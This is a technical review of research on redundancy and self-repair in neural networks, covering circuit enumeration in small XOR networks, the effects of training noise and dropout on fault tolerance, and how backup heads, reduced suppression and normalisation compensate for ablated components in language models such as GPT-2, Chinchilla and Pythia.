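### Many circuits can share one pathway

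The series builds on an earlier enumeration by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR and asked whether such a network has only one valid explanation. In their account, an explanation specifies where in the network the computation happens and which sequence of logic gates it carries out. XOR can be computed by several sequences, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

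The researchers listed every candidate and searched in two directions, from circuits to gate sequences and from gate sequences to circuits. Starting from a circuit, they checked how well it reproduced the network's behaviour, and then whether its neurons consistently matched the steps of a gate sequence. Starting from a gate sequence, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested a match by changing a step in the gate sequence, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the results.

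Both searches produced several incompatible explanations that met the criteria. The problem persisted with larger networks, longer or shorter training, noise, and training on several tasks at once.

The result on noise fits Scenario A. Noise can leave several valid circuits in place while making them behave more alike. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose, as Méloux and colleagues also point out. Predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, but understanding it might.

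A network can have many valid circuits and still have no backup pathway. Suppose it computes XOR by one route and has five other connections, any combination of which can be removed without changing the answer. This gives 2⁵ = 32 valid circuits, but they all use the same route, so they all fail if it breaks.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, varied the design and training of small MLPs on Boolean tasks and counted the circuits that did the same job. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more of these circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, were only weakly associated with unique circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits grew. Backup depends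 on the number of pathways, which can fall even as the number of circuits rises.

Even two circuits with no parts in common need not back each other up. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ always outputs 0

The network combines all six with XOR. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. The component v₁ alone computes this function. The components v₂ and v₄ together also compute it, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂.

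An enumeration would therefore list two separate circuits for the same task. But removing v₁ from the full network makes the output always 0, because v₃ and v₅ cancel the contribution of the second circuit, which is still intact. The second circuit would take over only if v₃ and v₅ were removed as well.

Removing one part at a time can also make a part look essential when it isn't. In the circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works on its own.

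In larger models, researchers can enumerate subcircuits only within a part chosen in advance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in small pretrained language models. This enumeration does not show whether neurons outside the 12 could take over.

### Noise also carries information

The comparison between Scenarios A and B cannot isolate the effect of noise itself, because the noise both penalised sensitivity to the inputs, as in Bishop's analysis, and supplied correctly labelled points across the square, which showed the network where the boundary runs. Bishop's result also applies only to small noise, and σ = 0.2 is not small when the boundary is 0.5 away. The series notes that the noise exposes more of the ideal boundary, and calls the findings suggestive.

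The distinction matters when trying to make circuits in a large model more robust by adding noise. If the subcircuits in Scenario A improved because the training data covered more of the task, more varied clean data might work as well, and noise that doesn't add coverage might have no effect.

Three further training conditions would help distinguish between the explanations. The first would train the network on clean, correctly labelled points spaced evenly over the square, which supplies the information without the randomness. The second would use only the four corners but penalize the slope of the output there. The third would keep the inputs clean and add the noise to the hidden neurons, so training includes no new labelled points. If only the evenly spaced points reproduced Scenario A, information would be the more likely explanation.

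Each condition needs many networks, and all conditions need the same sets of initial weights. Two networks that differ only in their random initial weights can end up with different boundaries, so comparing one network per condition can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the initial weights.

### Measuring shared failure directly

The posts compare plots of boundaries and scores for agreement with the full model. They report no correlation between the errors of two subcircuits. An XOR network constructed by hand shows how much this could leave unseen. Let its logit be

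f = ½|x₁ − x₂| − ½|x₁ + x₂ − 1|

Four hidden neurons can compute this if they use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), one pair of neurons computes the first absolute value and the other pair computes the second. The logit is positive exactly when one input is above 0.5 and the other below, so the full model has the ideal boundary.

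Over the four clean inputs, each term has an average size of ¼. Mean ablation of one pair or the other therefore leaves two subcircuits:

s₁ = ½|x₁ − x₂| − ¼
s₂ = ¼ − ½|x₁ + x₂ − 1|

Both are right on all four clean inputs. Now add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to each input, and take the right answer from the clean input. The error rates are:

| Event | Share of noisy inputs |
|---|---|
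| Full model wrong | 1.2% |
| s₁ wrong | 5.8% |
| s₂ wrong | 5.8% |
| s₁ and s₂ both wrong | 0.3% |

By symmetry, s₁ and s₂ have the same error rate at every noise level, so their error curves would coincide. But the correlation between their errors is about zero, because s₁ depends only on the difference between the inputs, s₂ depends only on the sum, and the noise in the difference is independent of the noise in the sum. The errors of s₁ and the full model have a correlation of 0.27, and the full model is right on about 87% of the inputs that s₁ gets wrong.

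Here the full model is as accurate as the noise permits, so training noise would have no wrong boundary to correct. The subcircuits are nearly five times as likely as the full model to be wrong, and they fail on different inputs. We would need experiments to find out whether training ever produces a network like this. The subcircuits in Scenario A look closer to the ideal boundary than s₁ and s₂ are.

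Measuring how often subcircuits fail together in trained XOR networks would take little compute. Because the networks have only two inputs, a program can evaluate the full model and every valid subcircuit on a grid of a million points and record where each is wrong. It can then calculate the error rates, overlap and correlation for any noise level by weighting each point by how often that noise produces it, without running the networks again. The comparison should include all the valid subcircuits, because picking only the best two leaves out the ones most likely to diverge.

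Some of the overlap in failures will come from the task. When noise moves an input across the ideal decision boundary, every accurate subcircuit gives the wrong answer, whether or not the subcircuits share neurons. Subcircuits from separately trained networks provide a baseline for this overlap. If two subcircuits of one network fail together more often than similarly accurate subcircuits of different networks do, the excess probably comes from the parts they share. The comparison could be repeated with noise on hidden neurons, both shared and unshared.

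The claim in the series would gain support if the full model's errors fell as training noise increased but many subcircuits' errors did not. It would lose practical importance if both fell together in nearly every network, even without a theorem guaranteeing that they must.

Correlations describe what usually happens. Hadad and colleagues provide a method for checking the worst case, and it already works on networks larger than these. They connect a copy of the circuit to the same input as the full model, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a region around given inputs. On four image datasets, circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs passed in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. When the search used the verifier to decide which parts to remove, all the circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits,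 the average rose from 12.6 neurons to 15.8. The search with the verifier took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for the search with sampled inputs.

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the circuit and the full model degrade together within the region it covers. If the circuit always stays within δ of the full model, the sizes of their errors differ by at most δ, so any large error in one must appear in the other. Two circuits certified against the same model are within 2δ of each other, so they fail together in the same sense. Ordinary training doesn't provide this guarantee, but researchers who can run the verification can select circuits that have it.

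## Experiments that change the noise used in training

The XOR networks in Scenarios A and B differed in training noise, but the author did not compare how well they withstand the loss of neurons. Other researchers have made similar comparisons on other tasks. They train similar networks with different kinds or amounts of noise, then remove parts and measure how much accuracy remains.

A network can keep working after a component is removed even if it has no backup, meaning a component that contributes more when the primary one is gone. Suppose the right output is 1. If ten components contribute 0.1 each, removing one leaves 0.9 without changing what the other nine contribute. If two components contribute 1 each and a later step caps the total at 1, removing either changes nothing, because the network had two copies. Accuracy after removal doesn't distinguish either case from a backup, and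 most of the older experiments measured only accuracy.

### Noise on weights and inputs

In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards (1992) added random noise to every weight during training, in proportion to the weight's size. The noise was up to 40% of the weight and shrank to 1% as training converged. They trained small networks either to recognise the 26 letters from grids of 5 × 5 pixels or to decide whether a patch of a face image showed an eye. For each task, they trained 35 networks at each of five noise levels, then deleted up to about a quarter of the connections at random. Networks trained with more noise tolerated the deletions better.

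Their analysis suggests why. For small noise, training acquires a penalty proportional to

Σ T² (∂f/∂T)²

where T is a weight, ∂f/∂T is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over all weights. Deleting a connection changes its weight by −T, so it changes the output by roughly −T(∂f/∂T). The penalty is therefore a sum of squared deletion effects, at least to a first approximation. That makes weight noise much more relevant to removal than input noise is.

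The penalty favours spreading contributions across many connections, though, rather than keeping a backup connection. If the contributions must add up to 1, the penalty is 1² = 1 when a single connection supplies all of it, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 when ten connections supply 0.1 each. Murray and Edwards predicted this more even dependence on the weights. It would explain the tolerance they measured even if no connection compensated for another.

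Noise added to an input disturbs all of that input's outgoing connections at once, so it doesn't test how much the network depends on any one of them. Studies of input noise usually measure how well networks tolerate damaged inputs. For example, Wiemann (2026) alternated clean and noisy images when training image classifiers, which then coped better with corrupted images (*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*). Engineers also train networks with noise to prepare them for analog chips, whose weights and arithmetic are slightly inaccurate, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Those networks have to tolerate small errors everywhere rather than the complete loss of a part.

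Adversarial training also disturbs only the inputs. For each training input, a program searches for the small change that most increases the full model's loss, and the network then trains on the changed input. Like input noise, this would not reduce the errors of 3n and −3n in the earlier example of two cancelling subcircuits. No published study appears to compare backup components in networks trained with and without adversarial examples.

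### Dropping units

Researchers disabled neurons during training well before dropout was named. According to Jim, Horne and Giles (1994), Sequin and Clay showed in 1990 that randomly disabling hidden neurons during training makes an MLP more tolerant of neuron failures.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how many neurons networks trained with dropout could lose before their accuracy fell. They trained MLPs to classify handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using true labels for some networks and random labels, which could only be memorised, for others. They then set a growing share of the neurons to zero. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until that share reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond it, the networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than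 those trained on true labels.

Morcos and colleagues had expected this sharp drop. A network that memorises can protect itself from dropout by copying each piece of information to a few more neurons, but training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Suppose a prediction needs 20 pieces of information, each stored in three neurons. With 10% of neurons missing, the chance of losing all three copies of a piece is 0.1³ = 0.001, so at least one copy of every piece survives about 98% of the time. With half the neurons missing, this falls to about 7%.

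On true labels, the networks were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so within this range the amount of dropout mattered less than what the network had learned. Another of their experiments used 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that differed only in initial weights, data order and learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst, so tolerance can evidently vary a good deal under the same training noise.

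They also tested batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation using its average and spread over the current batch of training examples. This introduces some noise, because the result for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. Four CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to removals than four trained without it. Batch normalisation also changes the scale of the activations and the course of training, so the noise may not be the cause of the added robustness.

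*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an image classifier trained with dropout, which randomly dropped half the channels in the fifth convolutional layer (a channel is a set of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the image). Removing a single unit after training did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did in a network trained without dropout, though overall accuracy was 2% lower with dropout. Each unit also carried less information about particular classes, and fewer units had an interpretable role. Dropout therefore seems to produce tolerance by spreading the work across more units, though these results don't rule out backups.

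Later work on language models changed how researchers interpret such results. McGrath and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues when they warn that measuring only the total effect of a removal can hide compensation. McGrath and colleagues also measure how each later layer's direct effect changes, which the image studies did not.

### Dropping whole layers

Some architectures tolerate the loss of a layer even without noise in training. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, so a signal can go through the block or skip it. With n blocks, there are 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them. In a network without skip connections, deleting a layer cuts the only route.

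In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that deleting almost any single block from a trained 110-layer residual image classifier had little effect, while deleting a layer from a plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. Most of the training signal in the residual network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. The researchers also tested stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips whole blocks at random during training. It made the residual networks only slightly more tolerant of deletions, since they were already tolerant without it.

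The number of routes doesn't measure the number of backups, because many routes share the same blocks and each block may make only a small improvement that the network can do without. But this work shows that a network's design can produce much of the tolerance that one might otherwise attribute to training noise.

### Did dropout create GPT-2's backup heads?

Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that normally copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small. They expected the circuit to fail, but backup heads took over the copying. They suggested that dropout was the cause, because it trains a model to work with some of its parts missing, but said the idea needed more work.

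The suggestion was reasonable, because dropout would have made the model train on some predictions without the name-copying heads' help. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-2's developers used a dropout rate of 0.1. In common implementations of GPT-2, dropout also applies to attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each earlier token. The three name-copying heads give the right name 59% of their attention on average. If dropout deletes the weight on that name, a head can no longer copy it. This would happen to any one head on about a tenth of predictions, and to all three at once on about one in a thousand.

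McGrath and colleagues tested whether compensation occurs without dropout by studying a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout or any form of layer dropping, such as stochastic depth. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer's direct effect increased. The later layer was a backup in the strict sense, and dropout cannot have caused this compensation.

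McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, but they have disproved only the general version, in which compensation requires dropout. Dropout may still have helped create the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because the same behaviour can have different causes in different models. The two experiments also used different tasks, and one removed a few heads while the other removed a whole layer. Even if GPT-2 small would have developed backups without dropout, dropout could have made them stronger or more numerous.

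Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in LLaMA-7B, whose developers don't report using dropout, which is more evidence against the general version. When they ablated one of the model's late attention heads, a single neuron in the last MLP block often made up for at least a tenth of the lost contribution. This is weaker evidence of backups than the Chinchilla result, because many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's contribution and did so less once it was gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applies its more direct search for backups to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

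A direct test would be to train the same language model with and without dropout and compare the backup pathways. Liu and colleagues have trained suitable models, but for a different purpose. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and versions of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with rates that included 0 and 0.3. The models without dropout performed better. The researchers then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, assuming that a fact is easier to change if the model stores it in one place.

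MEND, an editing method that changes a model's weights, succeeded more often on BERT without dropout. The difference was small but consistent across five random seeds. ReFT, which changes the model's internal representations, worked equally well with and without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. Their results are compatible with that, but they didn't remove one copy and check whether another took over. Another possible explanation for MEND's result is that the model without dropout is better overall.

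Liu and colleagues have released their models, so a test would not require new training. Researchers could ablate the same kinds of heads in the Pythia models trained at each dropout rate, then compare how much the direct effects of later components change. If those effects grew more at higher dropout rates across several training runs, that would support the idea that dropout contributes to backup behavior.

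### Training for smaller circuits

Some recent training methods aim to concentrate a task in fewer parts, which one might expect to reduce redundancy. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on simple children's stories, adding gates that keep only the k most relevant units at each point and switch off the rest. The training loss is the sum of the full model's loss and the loss of this reduced model. After training, the model runs without the gates, as an ordinary transformer.

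Like dropout, self-ablation trains reduced networks, but it removes the units that its gates score as least relevant, which trains the model to rely on the remaining ones. Dropout removes units regardless of their importance, so the model also learns to work without important ones.

An automated search for the IOI circuit found 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the eight self-ablating versions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. The smaller circuits suggest that the task is more localised, but they don't necessarily mean that the model has fewer backups, because such searches tend to discard backups. Ferrao and colleagues did not test how well the models perform when the circuit is damaged.

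Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did include a removal test in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

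OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that performance on a task collapsed when the researchers ablated its circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact. In the quotation-mark example, deleting the circuit's few connections was enough to make the model fail. So the rest of the model contained no adequate replacement. Attributing this to sparsity would require removing comparable circuits from the matched dense models and finding that those models lost less performance.

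The sparse models still contained some redundancy. In a circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, two successive attention layers wrote almost the same signal to the residual stream. Setting the second layer's signal to zero raised the model's overall loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer mostly repeated the first, but the first did not compensate by becoming stronger when the second was missing. It is easy to confuse redundancy with compensation when looking only at what each part computes.

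The bracket circuit is also a rare case where a subcircuit and the full model fail together. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The sparse and dense models also tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points.

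These results are for one circuit and for whole models. No study appears to have measured how training noise changes the correlation between subcircuits' failures. The existing evidence is about how much damage a network tolerates, and that tolerance could increase whether its subcircuits' errors became more or less correlated.

### Other explanations for compensation

It is puzzling that a model can compensate for losing parts if it never loses any during training. McGrath and colleagues point out that this ability seems to waste parameters, since the damage never occurs in normal use. They conjecture that a kind of natural dropout might occur during training, in which a weight update occasionally breaks a component and the model benefits from having another that can do the same job. There is no direct evidence for this. Researchers could look for it by saving a model at short intervals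 during training and checking whether components suddenly stop working and whether backups appear afterwards.

McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving features overlapping patterns of activity. Several components might then carry part of the same information, so some of it would survive if one were removed. The sparse models are loosely consistent with this, because their training discourages such overlap and the rest of the model could not replace the circuits. But sparse training changes much else about a model. Overlap is also a better explanation for why information might survive than for why a later component would start contributing more.

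The iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, offers a reason why a later head could replace an ablated one without training on damaged networks. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer, which each layer adjusts toward a better one. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. The later head only needs training on text where no earlier head has done the job.

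Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, so they don't serve only as backups. When the researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the usual name-copying heads read, the backup heads began to copy names. But this swap also removed the effects of every layer in between, so the change can't be attributed specifically to a signal that the names had not yet been copied. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output to its own input made that head contribute less, as one would expect if the output marked the head's job as finished. Other heads responded by contributing more.

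The hypothesis cannot explain everything. Rushing and Nanda report that some basic heads, such as those that find the previous token, do not seem to have replacements, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Some steps in the IOI circuit also depend on earlier ones in a fixed order, which is hard to describe as repeatedly improving one guess. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two components that do exactly the same thing on all text, but components with different overall roles can still do the same thing on a narrow task like IOI.

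Some compensation may serve no purpose. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda found that this raises the correct token's logit and offsets part of the removal's effect, even when no later component has changed its output. The counteracting neurons in LLaMA-7B may be similar. They could exist to limit overconfidence and compensate only because a removal leaves them less to counteract. Neither effect would require the model to have been damaged during training.

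## Removing one part of a language model and measuring what compensates

The first evidence that a language model can make up for a missing part came from a search for overlooked components. Wang and colleagues had traced the last step of the IOI task in GPT-2 small to the three name-copying heads, which they called name movers. Most steps in the circuit involved several heads doing similar work, so they removed all three name movers at once to look for others they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

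They removed the heads by mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. They then measured each remaining head's direct effect with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another sentence but lets the change travel only along chosen routes, in this case those that reach the model's output without passing through other heads. Several heads that had contributed little before the removal now contributed most. Of the two heads that normally lower the right name's score, one now lowered it less and the other raised it.

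Wang and colleagues called eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. They chose heads whose effect passed a 2% threshold and that didn't already belong to another group, a selection they describe as arbitrary. In the undamaged model, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one follows the wrong name's second mention. The eight heads therefore aren't spare copies of one part, although all of them favour the right answer once the name movers are removed.

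### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in factual recall, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Their Chinchilla model has 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. They ablated each part in turn by replacing its output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They repeated this with 15 other prompts because the result of any single replacement was noisy. They compared the direct effect of each later layer on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

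Removing attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

These responses resemble the two versions of the toy equation y = x + f(x, u), in which f either replaces a missing x or always cancels x. McGrath and colleagues call the second version erasure. Real erasure is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the component's direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair, even though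 no other component has taken over the removed component's role.

For every ablation, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the removed layer. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large it was. It would be 100% if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss. The slope of the relationship measures the size of the compensation, and it was below 1 at every layer after the 13th. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit.

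The 92% is also weak evidence for backups, because almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers that erased less. Attention layers played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier. The relationship did not hold in the earliest layers, because those layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on general text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. For Pythia-1B, they did this on a million tokens.

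Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair can exceed the removed head's direct effect, and it can also be negative. Suppose the head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5. If the logit rises by 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.7. If the logit falls by 0.6, self-repair is −0.1, which they call breakage, because later components contributed 0.1 less without the head.

The measure sums gains and losses across later components, so it can understate how much the rest of the network contributed to the repair. A result of 0.3 could mean that some components gained 0.3 and none lost any, or that some gained 0.5 while others lost 0.2.

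Rushing and Nanda found that when they removed an attention head from the later layers, the rest of the model often partly compensated on average, which they call self-repair. This held for many heads, in models of several sizes and families. The amount of compensation varied far more between individual tokens than the averages suggest. On some tokens almost nothing compensated for the missing head, and on others the model did better without it. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but this effect had no clear relation to the model's loss when the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

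Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied the same kind of measure to one of GPT-2 small's name movers while fine-tuning the model on the IOI task. The head's self-repair grew roughly linearly at first, then shifted abruptly.

### How later heads take over

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of GPT-2 small and found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

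When a name mover copies "Mary", part of its output points in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed only that part from what the later heads read, and the contributions of most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the output must therefore control those heads.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Removing the main name-copying heads completely made the backup heads contribute more. Hiding the name-copying heads' output from the backup heads alone did not have this effect, so the signal that triggers compensation seems to reach the backup heads at least partly through other components.

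This complicates the iterative inference hypothesis, in which a head that completes a task leaves a signal that later heads use as input. The signal may exist, but in the Pythia models it apparently doesn't pass directly from the name-copying heads to their backups. The weights of GPT-2 small, however, suggest a direct influence, so the two model families may differ.

### How suppression lifts

The two heads that lower the right name's score have a use outside the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues studied the stronger one, the head numbered 7 in layer 10, and found that its main role is copy suppression. It works in three steps:

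1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes a better continuation such as "war" more likely.

To test this account, they removed everything the head does except these steps. The steps alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on general text. The head also makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, so it is useful even when the model is intact.

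In the IOI task, the right answer repeats a word from earlier in the prompt. The name movers predict "Mary", and the suppressing heads partly undo that prediction. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the suppressing heads do less and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect rose, and attributed 39% of the total rise to the two suppressing heads. A large part of the original backup result therefore comes from reduced suppression rather than from other heads taking over the name movers' job.

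Heads that suppress predictions can also compensate for one another. If the head in layer 10 stops lowering a repeated word's logit, the word remains strongly predicted, and the second suppressing head, in layer 11, suppresses it more, which keeps the prediction down.

MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head by lowering the correct token's logit less than they did before. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. On most of the tokens they examined, that neuron compensated in this way. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed that these neurons were lowering it.

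Different neurons compensated on different tokens, and none was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final MLP layer change slightly after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out. A few neurons can therefore account for much of the repair even though many others also respond.

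### How normalisation rescales what is left

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were also partly repaired. This is surprising because no head or MLP block comes after them, as the model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP block in parallel. The only step left is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size.

Suppose removing a head changes the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is the old logit plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

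change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the old logit is 10, the change in direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair by their measure, even though no component has changed its output.

The ratio S/S′ is usually above 1 because a head that strongly supports the right answer tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

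They roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They used the top 2% of tokens for each head and capped the repair on each token between 0% and 100% to limit the effect of extreme values. The capped average would also be 30% if normalisation more than replaced the head on three tokens out of ten and did nothing on the others. The paper also describes the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

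Later studies found that normalisation played a smaller role in compensation. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which about 0.14 came from normalisation. In models that judged whether statements were true, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to rescaling.

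Some of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers measured different things. Rushing and Nanda used the logit of the correct token, while the two later studies used the gap between right and wrong answers. Rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a gap of 4. The study of true and false statements also replaced values with those from an opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting them would.

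Whether rescaling counts as repair depends on how one defines a direct effect. Most of these studies calculate it with the divisor held at its original value, so any rescaling appears as compensation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the final divisor change when calculating the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small. The usual calculation was off from their values by an average of 49% of the effect's size. Researchers subtract the direct effect to calculate self-repair, so this large error carries over into their estimates of self-repair.

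Baroni and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 models to work without the variable divisor, and the models' predictions became only slightly worse. In these models, the two ways of calculating direct effects give exactly the same result. Repeating the ablation experiments on them would show how much compensation remains without rescaling, although the retraining might also have changed the backup heads.

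### Which responses a subcircuit keeps

A subcircuit can lose some of these mechanisms and keep others. Suppression can weaken only if the mask keeps the suppressing heads and their inputs, and a backup can respond only if the mask keeps its inputs. Normalisation can still compensate unless the researcher holds the divisor constant, because the remaining residual stream still goes through the final division.

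The "naive" IOI circuit leaves out the suppressing heads and the backup heads, so it lacks both kinds of response. It still closely matches the full model on ordinary sentences, perhaps partly because the missing suppression offsets the loss of other useful heads.

### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues extended these experiments to six Pythia models trained on the same data, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the IOI task and an exact accounting rule:

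drop in logit difference = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalisation

The response of other components includes some heads contributing more, others opposing the answer less, and changes in MLP layers, so it doesn't measure backup alone. The researchers weakened or removed name-copying heads until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test while holding the main backup heads at their outputs from the undamaged model. In a third test, they also held two suppressing heads this way.

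| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative drop means the model did better after the damage. The three smaller models restored all of the lost contribution, while the three larger ones restored between 32% and 46%. The larger models still had useful backups. In the 12B model, the changes in the other heads' contributions added up to only 0.07 logits, yet holding 34 backup heads fixed increased the drop by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses of some heads may cancel those of others, but have not tested this.

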